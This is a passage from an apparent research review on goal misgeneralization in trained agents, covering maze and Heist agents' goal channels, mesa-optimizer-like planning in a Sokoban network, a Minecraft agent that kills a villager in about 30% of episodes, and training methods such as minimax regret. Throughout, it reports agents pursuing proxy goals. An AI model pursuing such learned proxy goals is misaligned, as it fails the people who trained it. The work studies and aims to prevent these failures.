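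The commenter accepted that motivation must reduce to simpler operations, but maintained that the distinction matters for control. Editing beliefs can redirect a simple agent, but the effect of a changed belief may be hard to predict in an agent that makes complicated plans. Editing that agent's values might work more reliably, if it has a separable part that holds them. The team agreed that editing beliefs was not a practical way to control advanced systems, and said it was more interested in how motivation is organized.

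### Correlated features without a goal

The network may also have learned many visual cues that went with the right move in training, without representing the corner as a destination. There is a precedent in the agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained, whose apparent preference for yellow came from the colour grid each one happened to use.

For the maze, this explanation predicts that the agent's destination will sometimes look arbitrary, and that changes to the image will redirect the agent even when they don't change which square is the corner. The agent stops at a dead end short of the corner and is drawn to an added corridor, and both behaviors fit this explanation. It also predicts that a search for a single circuit representing the corner would fail, and nobody has found one. But the search was brief and could have missed one.

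The agent's skill is harder to explain by cues, since it solves mazes it has never seen and goes left when the route requires it. The cues would have to depend on the layout of the whole route, not just the walls next to the agent. If they do so reliably for one destination, saying that the agent follows cues is less different from saying that it has a goal.

The cheese-tracking channels are also hard to explain without goals. Editing one activation can send the agent to an empty square by whatever route the maze allows, so part of the network uses a position that researchers can change. An account without goals is more convincing if it covers only the agent's movement toward the corner. The network might have something like a goal for the cheese and a collection of habits that lead up and to the right.

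Shard theory and this mixed account predict different results from editing the network. If reaching the corner is a goal in the same sense as reaching the cheese, some edit should redirect the agent's corner-seeking to another place, as editing channel 55 does for its cheese-seeking. If corner-seeking is a collection of habits, researchers could weaken the habits one by one but would find no single position to change. Setting channel 121 to zero weakened one such tendency, but this result doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because the channel helps the agent go up whether that leads to the corner or to the cheese.

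## After 2023: goal representations in other networks

The maze agent had one object to find, and eleven channels tracked it. For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a student supervised by Jonathan Shock studied an agent whose target changes as it plays Heist, the game that Langosco and colleagues had modified for their experiment with keys and chests. In the unmodified game, the agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), because each key opens a lock that blocks the way, and then reaches a gem, which is the only object that earns a reward.

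The network had five convolutional layers, compared with 15 in the maze network. The student trained it with PPO for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels, and it mastered the game.

### One set of channels for four targets

The student put a single object at the end of one arm of a T-shaped maze and let the agent walk to it. At each step, the student recorded the activations for four versions of the same picture, in which the object was a blue key, a green key, a red key or the gem. The same channels were active for all four objects, and only their average activation depended on the object. If each target had its own channels, different channels should have become active for each object. As the agent walked, the four averages rose and fell almost in parallel, with a mean correlation of 0.956 in one convolutional layer and 0.931 in a later one.

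The first layer is an exception. Five of its channels could each detect blue keys with more than 90% accuracy, five others could do the same for red keys, and three could do so for the gem. The network therefore starts with separate detectors and merges their signals in later layers. A probe on those later layers could still identify the current target with 97 to 99% accuracy.

The shared signal in the channels may represent the stage of the game rather than the target. The agent always collects the keys in the same order, so the next target also indicates how far the game has progressed. A picture with only a gem in it looks like the end of a level. The T-shaped maze cannot distinguish between these explanations.

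Another possibility is that the targets have separate features, each spread over several channels. Researchers often try to separate such features with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to encode a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero for any given input, and to reconstruct the activations from that list. Each number is a candidate feature and may have a clearer meaning than any single channel.

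The student trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The agent played about as well with the reconstructed activations as with the real ones, so the autoencoders had kept what the agent needed. But their features were no cleaner than the channels. A single feature still served several targets at different strengths, so the student concluded that the targets really do share channels.

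This is reasonable evidence, though researchers have used sparse autoencoders much less on game-playing networks than on language models. In *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness*, DuPlessie (2026) tried them on a small network trained by reinforcement learning. The autoencoders found some readable features but also had many "dead" ones that never became active, which suggests that the method needs adapting to such networks.

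### Changing the target with one number

If the size of the activations encodes the target, changing their size should change where the agent goes. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with one object in each arm and no locks, so the agent could walk straight to the gem. Unedited, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of runs. When the student added 4.8 to every activation in a late convolutional layer, it went to the green key in 94%. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52%. The agent could still find its way around after these edits, and the uniform offsets redirected it far more precisely than steering vectors like those from the maze study.

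The way the activations change during ordinary play partly explains this. Many are strongly negative at the start of a level and rise towards zero as the agent collects objects. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Raising all the activations therefore makes the start of a level resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. The student is unsure why lowering them sends the agent to the red key, and could not predict which offset would produce which target.

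The negative activations also map the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. When the student set them to zero in three of the four arms, the agent went to the remaining arm every time, although nothing blocked the others. It still avoided the zeroed arms when the student shuffled the objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this behaviour.

Like the cheese-tracking channels, this map marks places, but it does so with negative values, regardless of what is there. The student also describes these values as suppressing future targets. That seems wrong, or at least incomplete, because zeroing the values for an arm would then remove the suppression and should attract the agent to that arm.

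The student also set a single activation to a chosen value, much as Mini and colleagues had done with channel 55. This could redirect the agent, but most of the values that worked were beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the channel normally produces. The student warns that such edits exploit structure in the weights and may not imitate the network's normal operation. The same warning applies to the offsets. Setting activations to zero is better evidence, because zero is within their normal range. Another limitation is that most of the results come from one saved version of one network.

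The 93% looks like a mild case of goal misgeneralization, though the thesis was not about that. The agent competently fetches a key even though keys are useless without locks. It can still go on to the gem afterwards, in which case the mistake only delays it. Using the offsets to send the agent to the gem, which earned the reward, was much harder than using them to switch it from one useless key to another. In the late layer, they sent it to the gem in at most 3% of runs, and the best result from any layer was 50%, from the first.

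### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues suggested that some trained networks would choose their actions by search. The Heist and maze studies found signals that affect where an agent goes, but they did not show that it uses search. The best evidence for search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

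Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent whose recurrent network keeps a memory from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move. The agent has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets these sequences influence what it does.

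For each square of the board, researchers trained a probe to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probe received only the 32 activations at that position in a layer, yet it did far better than a probe given the raw board. The predictions formed routes that usually connected the boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they improved when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. In some levels, the agent began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. This is the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, and it comes from selected examples.

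The interventions are more conclusive. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. With these edits in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of levels and, in a second set, pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

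Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe in a network of the same design, because individual channels stand for directions. A "right" channel, for example, has high values at each square from which a box will move right. They identified 59 channels that hold parts of the plan and erased what those channels carried from one step to the next. This reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

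They also worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

1. Some filters start short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Other filters extend each piece by one square at a time, in the direction its channel stands for.
3. If a route runs into an obstacle, a negative value appears there, and the same filters carry it back along the route until the route disappears.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

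Four other networks, trained from different random seeds, contained the same kinds of filters. Multiplying the route-extending filters by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

### Whether this is the search predicted in 2019

In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) described the aim of the work, then in progress, as "empirically testing mesa-optimizers". The 2025 paper, which Garriga-Alonso co-wrote, concludes that mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one.

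The part of the conclusion about search is well supported. The network forms alternative routes, discards those that fail and acts on one that remains, and the weights show how. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective, as the 2019 definition requires. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations in the direction channels resemble a value function because they determine which route wins. But the aim of getting boxes to targets enters mainly through the filters that start routes there. This could be described either as an objective or as an aim built into the search procedure.

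Either way, the agent learned and pursues the intended goal of putting boxes on targets. The edits that Bush and colleagues counted as successful changed its route but not its goal, because the agent still had to solve the level.

The network's computation differs from its training reward in one small way. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1 points, but the direction channels do not record how long a route is. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. Connecting first is therefore a proxy for being shortest, and Taufeeque and colleagues exploited it to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They call the difference benign.

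The Sokoban studies therefore support the premise that training can produce internal search, but they do not show a network searching for ways to reach a wrong goal. Researchers could test for this by training a Sokoban agent with the targets always in one part of the board, then moving the targets. If the agent still pushed boxes to the old area, the filters that start the routes would be the obvious place to look for the cause.

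It is also unclear how common such search is. The network repeatedly runs the same computation before each move, which favours search, and players who do not look ahead do badly at Sokoban. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without this recurrent design, and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

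### Agents without a readable goal

Researchers have also looked for goals and failed to find them. *Searching for Goals* studied an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The agent was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 5 million weights. Probes on its activations accurately predicted which of several likely goals it was pursuing, but probes that saw only the game's data did equally well, because the situation usually makes the next sensible goal obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not redirect the agent.

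Editing the weights worked better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and then copied the weights that had changed most into the original. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. But those weights came from training on the new goal, so the result does not show that the original agent already had that goal stored. The researchers think the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range reasoning that anyone could redirect. They did not test whether it had learned a wrong goal.

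In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a larger agent with 250 million parameters. VPT learned Minecraft from videos of human players and then from rewards for making a diamond pickaxe. It normally begins by chopping down a tree. The researchers used invisible barriers to confine a villager in brown clothes and placed leaves above him. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death.

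Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but also say the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. If so, it was still trying to collect wood, as intended, and the fault was in its perception. Their internal experiments do not establish whether the goal or the perception was at fault. In a recorded episode, they set 8,192 internal outputs to zero, one at a time, and the probability of an attack changed noticeably only when the agent was already unsure whether to attack. They did not locate a representation of a tree, a villager or a goal.

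### A language model on a grid

In February 2026, Arghal and colleagues tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B on grids. The model received each grid as text, with instructions to take as few steps as possible. Its goal came from the prompt, whereas the maze agent had to learn its goal from rewards.

The model mostly did as instructed. On the smallest grids (7 by 7), 97.3% of its moves were optimal, and on the largest (15 by 15), 78.7% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model evidently was not biased towards any particular corner.

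The model did sometimes collect keys it did not need. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

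This is the study's best evidence of a wrong goal, but it is weak. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs without the door, and mistaken moves were rare. The prompt also explained at length how keys and doors work, which may have suggested that the key mattered. The Heist agent's preference for a useless key was much stronger.

The probes tested whether the model's activations encoded the layout of the grid. Given activations from the end of the prompt and a square's coordinates, they predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for only 39.1% of squares, but a probe with a hidden layer reached 75.7%. The latter placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, and was worse at walls. After the model had written out its reasoning, accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%, perhaps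 because the model then needed to represent only its next move.

On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map reconstructed from its activations, compared with about 87% on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that the model acts on its internal map. But if the reconstruction captured that map accurately, the moves should have fitted it better than they fitted the real grid. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the probe, which has to choose one position for a goal that the model locates only vaguely. When they allowed several candidate positions, the fit was better than for the real grid, though extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as optimal.

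The errors in the map also weaken the finding that 57.9% of the model's mistakes were correct moves on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues report that, of the moves that were wrong on this map, 61.1% were right on the real grid for the largest grids and 86.6% for the smallest. The model evidently had information that the probe missed. A faulty map will also make some real mistakes look sensible by chance, so inaccurate beliefs probably explain fewer of the failures than the 57.9% suggests.

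The researchers also tried to read the model's plans with a decoder. It predicted the model's next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The decoded plans were much less complete than the routes that researchers could read from the Sokoban agent.

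The study's interventions did not connect the map to the model's behaviour. In 456 runs, replacing one layer's activations with those from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere never changed the model's move. Replacing the activations in all layers at once did change it, but doing this across the description of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid. In the maze network, by contrast, changing a single activation could send the agent to a new place. The probes also had no category for keys, so the study does not show what happened inside the model when it moved towards a useless key.

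*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a more direct link between a readable goal and behaviour. In language models writing programs in several steps, the researchers found attention heads (components that carry information between parts of the text) whose output encodes the model's next step. Inserting this output could make the model carry out the same step in a different programming language, so it encodes more than the next words. A probe could also turn it into a plain English description.

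Most of this work studied models doing their assigned task, but the same readouts also gave information about a misaligned model's intentions. They could therefore help find a wrong goal that nobody had guessed in advance. They would not by themselves show that the goal came from misgeneralization, since a model can also learn a bad goal from training that rewarded it.

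## After 2023: predicting from training which goal an agent will learn

Finding a goal inside a network does not explain why training produced that goal rather than another. Some researchers study this question by varying the training and comparing the resulting agents, without examining the networks' internals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* when training allows an agent to learn a wrong goal, and whether a different training objective could prevent it.

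### When a wrong goal scores well enough

The setting has a true goal, which the reward expresses, and a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. For example, if the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels the agent meets after training.

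Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score over the training levels. Since real training is imperfect, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds a policy whose average score is within ε of the best. They prove, for scores between 0 and 1, that if α is no larger than ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly and, after training, falls short of the best true score by more than βC. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α.

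The proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires two goals that coincide exactly in training. Here the training data can contain evidence against the proxy, as long as that evidence is rare.

The alternative objective uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score. Minimax regret training is meant to find the policy whose highest regret on any level is as low as possible. A perfect policy has zero regret on every level, so a policy within ε of the optimum has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.

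Suppose that reaching the cheese is worth 1, that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes and 90% of later ones, and that the margin ε is 0.02. A mouse that always runs to the corner, and gets nothing when the cheese is elsewhere, averages 0.99 in training. That is within the margin, so ordinary training may produce this mouse, which would average only 0.10 in the later mazes. Minimax regret is based on the mouse's worst mazes, where the cheese is elsewhere and its regret is 1, fifty times the margin. A policy that stays within the margin in every maze would average at least 0.98 after training.

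Like that earlier proof, the result about ordinary training leaves out inductive bias, so it shows only that misgeneralization is possible. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2% of levels prevented most of the failure.

The guarantee for minimax regret also has conditions. The agent must be able to tell which level it is in, because no policy can be perfect on two levels that look the same but need different actions. The designers do not have to identify the proxy, but their level generator must be able to produce distinguishing levels, which separate the proxy from the true goal, and the reward in those levels must be correct.

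### Finding the rare levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid mazes. In one, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and touching either object ends the episode. The third usually has three keys and ten chests, but its distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

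Ordinary training drew its levels from this fixed mixture. The regret-based methods also stored levels on which the agent seemed to have high regret, and trained it on those. One, PLR⊥, could only store levels drawn from the mixture, while another, ACCEL, also made altered copies of stored levels.

With ordinary training, agents in the corner and key mazes pursued the proxy until about 10% of training levels distinguished it from the intended goal. In the dish maze, the threshold was about 1%. Agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish, so the failure was not simply incompetence. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods prevented it when 1% of levels were distinguishing.

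These methods fell short of the guarantee. When distinguishing levels were extremely rare, the methods had few or none to store. ACCEL succeeded even when none of the original levels were distinguishing, provided its alterations could move the cheese out of the corner, but those alterations then supplied the missing levels. Maps of the agents' scores for each cheese position also showed that some agents still failed at certain positions.

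Regret was also hard to measure, because it requires knowing the best possible score. The practical estimate instead used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on the level. In the key maze, an agent rarely scores well by luck when chests are scarce, so a bad performance can look close to the best possible. ACCEL with this estimate did worse there than ordinary training. When the researchers computed the best score exactly, ACCEL was robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tested.

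Choosing training levels by lowest score instead of highest regret does not work. In the corner maze, this method filled about 80% of its store with mazes where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels. No agent can score on those mazes, so the agent learns nothing from them. A method that selects levels with high regret discards them because their regret is zero.

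The dish experiment also shows that the goal an agent learns depends on how its input represents each object, as well as on how rare the distinguishing levels are. The network received the dish's position in six separate input grids and the cheese's position in one. When the researchers gave each object one grid, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Adding grids for the dish made the agent much more likely to learn to pursue it. The theorem is the same for both representations, so predicting which goal an agent will learn also requires knowing what the network learns most easily.

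### Why the corner may come first

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer a theory of the order in which an agent learns policies. It describes an idealized learner that spreads its belief over all possible network weights. After n episodes, the learner favours the policy with the lowest value of roughly

nG + λ log n

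where G is the policy's regret on the training levels and λ measures its complexity. A policy is simple in this sense if many nearby settings of the weights perform almost as well. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so a simple policy with high regret can win early and lose later. The switch comes at the number of episodes n* for which

n*/log n* = (difference in λ)/(difference in G)

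Suppose, with invented numbers, that going to the cheese has a complexity 50 higher than going to the corner and a regret 0.5 lower. The switch from the corner to the cheese then comes after about 650 episodes. If mazes with the cheese outside the corner were ten times rarer, the difference in regret would be about 0.05, and the switch would come after about 9,100 episodes.

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a version of the corner maze with no inner walls. In the run they illustrate, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the others. The agent first moved up or left at random, then headed for the top left, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese. Their estimate of λ rose sharply each time the agent's behaviour changed.

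This agrees with Betley's guess that the maze network learned to go to the corner before it learned about cheese. It also fits a result from the dish maze, where agents given ordinary training with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing when trained beyond the usual 200 million steps. When these levels were rarer still, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million. The theory concerns an idealized learner, and its exact relation to gradient descent is unknown.

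### Choices between unfamiliar objects

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Jason Brown and Edward Young, tries to predict an agent's preferences from its whole training history. Its agents move through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The training objects come in three colours and four shapes, making 12 combinations.

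Brown and Young trained 12 agents, each on a different object, then trained copies of them on a second object that was always red or black, which gave 96 more agents. They tested all 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using every one of the 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object each agent reached first over 100 episodes per pair. Some of these objects had a colour or shape that no agent had pursued in training. For their modelling, they added 190 agents trained with a worthless second object in the maze, for a total of 298.

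Training had never required a choice between two rewarding objects, so the agents' choices could have been haphazard. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B depending only on the difference between the two scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. Averaged over the larger set of agents, the scores identified the object chosen more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

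Each agent's choices therefore mostly follow a single ranking. A consistent ranking is weaker evidence of a goal than it sounds, because an agent that walked towards whatever most resembled its training object would also have one.

Earlier training also affected the rankings of the 108 agents. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. Reversing the order of two such objects could change the final preferences considerably.

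This resembles blocking in animal learning. An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. A similar effect could preserve a proxy, since an agent that already gets the reward by going to the corner has little left to learn about the cheese.

### A model with ten hidden numbers

Brown and Young's model represents what an agent has learned by ten numbers, w, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object is a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. Its value to the agent is

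v = φ · Sw

where S is a table of saliencies, which determine how strongly training on each feature affects later choices. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ).

The model simulates training by adjusting w to make the agent more likely to reach its training object. A term that rewards some randomness stops the adjustment when the object's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ. If w₀ is the starting list, the result is

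w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · Sw₀)/‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

The fraction is the remaining gap to the target, scaled by the object's saliencies, and Sᵀφ divides the change among the features.

Suppose that shapes have saliency 2 and colours 1, that the starting weights are zero, and that the target value is 2. An agent trains on red crosses:

1. Sᵀφ is 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red", and its squared length is 2² + 1² = 5.
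2. The gap to the target is 2, so the weights become 2/5 × 2 = 0.8 for "cross" and 2/5 × 1 = 0.4 for "red".
3. Multiplying by the saliencies again gives a value of 1.6 for the shape and 0.4 for the colour, which add up to 2.

A blue cross is therefore worth 1.6 to this agent and a red ring 0.4. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent will reach the cross first 67% of the time, the ring first 20%, and neither 13%.

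Now suppose that the same agent trains on red rings. They are already worth 0.4, so training has to add only 1.6.

| Feature | Value after red crosses | Value after red crosses, then red rings |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Red | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| Ring | 0 | 1.28 |

The example reproduces the observed pattern. Crosses keep their value, red gains value, and rings are worth less than the 1.6 they would have reached without the earlier training. The agent would choose a blue cross over a blue ring, although it trained on rings last.

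The full model also lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Brown and Young compared it with simpler versions, using a measure of error that is zero for a perfect prediction.

| Version of the model | Error on training histories left out of the fitting | Error on two-stage agents after fitting only one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
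| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No influence between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome the same probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last column is the most impressive, because the model predicted the effects of a kind of training it had not been fitted to. Its predictions are still far from perfect. When Brown and Young left out episodes where the agent reached neither object, the full model identified the preferred object in 79% of pairs, compared with 72% for the version that used only the last stage.

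### Why shape wins here and colour won in 2022

In Brown and Young's mazes, the agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, whereas the agent in the 2022 maze with a yellow gem and a red line followed colour. Brown and Young point to earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape. But the 2022 agent was also a convolutional network, so the type of network cannot explain the difference by itself.

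Image resolution is a more likely reason. Brown and Young drew each maze square with 16 by 16 pixels, enough to tell a cross from a ring. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the largest 2022 mazes a visible gem or line took up only one to four pixels, which leaves the agent almost no shape to learn.

The background matters too. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents with plain black or grey backgrounds instead of textured ones, the agents treated red and green lines more similarly when the alternative was a yellow gem. Brown and Young did not compare backgrounds, but their floor must be lighter than black for black objects to be visible. If it is white, red and blue crosses look the same in the image's green channel, dark against a light floor, so a network that used this channel would recognize crosses of either colour.

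Even in the newer mazes, agents do not always learn to pursue shape over color. In the fitted model, crosses have the highest saliency, but red and blue have higher saliencies than diamonds. If the starting weights are zero, shape accounts for about 67% of the model's value for a red cross but only 44% for a red diamond. The agent trained on red diamonds did pursue red objects more than diamonds. Black had a very low saliency, probably because the walls were also black. A saliency therefore describes a network on a particular set of images, and predicting what an agent would learn in CoinRun would require measuring saliencies again.

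### Whether a prediction is an explanation

The model partly explains why an agent has its preferences, because it predicts how they would have differed under different training. Brown and Young checked such predictions against agents with other training histories. For someone choosing how to train an agent, these predictions may be more useful than a diagram of the finished network.

The model does not identify a mechanism inside the agent, because Brown and Young fitted the ten numbers to behaviour and did not look for them among the network's 4.8 million parameters. The version that ignores the order of training describes a different learning process but fits almost as well, so a good fit is weak evidence that training works as the model describes. The model also cannot explain differences between agents with the same training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found many such differences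 when they changed only the random seed, including one agent that trained on red lines but slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, so their data cannot show how often such differences occur.

The model's "value" also reflects both what an agent can perceive and what it pursues. An agent may ignore black rings because reaching them is not its goal or because it cannot tell them from walls, and the model assigns them a low value in both cases. Knowing the maze network's training history would likewise not be enough to tell whether it pursues the corner as a goal, follows habits that lead there, or misjudges where the cheese is.

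Inspecting the agents' networks could separate these possibilities. In the agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses, researchers could look for channels that track crosses wherever they appear. If those channels exist and the agent still ignores blue crosses, the earlier training has limited what the agent pursues rather than what it detects. Brown and Young note that their results also fit a known tendency of networks to lose their ability to learn as training continues, and inspecting the network could show whether this had happened. In the agent that still prefers diamonds after training on crosses, researchers could disable the channels that track diamonds and see whether the preference disappears.

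The network can also change without a visible change in behaviour. In every run, after the agent had learned to go straight to the cheese, Elliott and colleagues' estimate of λ gradually fell while the policy stayed nearly the same. The way the network implemented the policy was changing, and a model fitted to behaviour would not have detected this. But λ is a single number and can't identify what changed, and the agent had already trained with the cheese in every position. Repeating the measurement on agents trained only with the cheese in the corner, then testing them with the cheese elsewhere, would show whether such hidden changes affect which goal an agent pursues.
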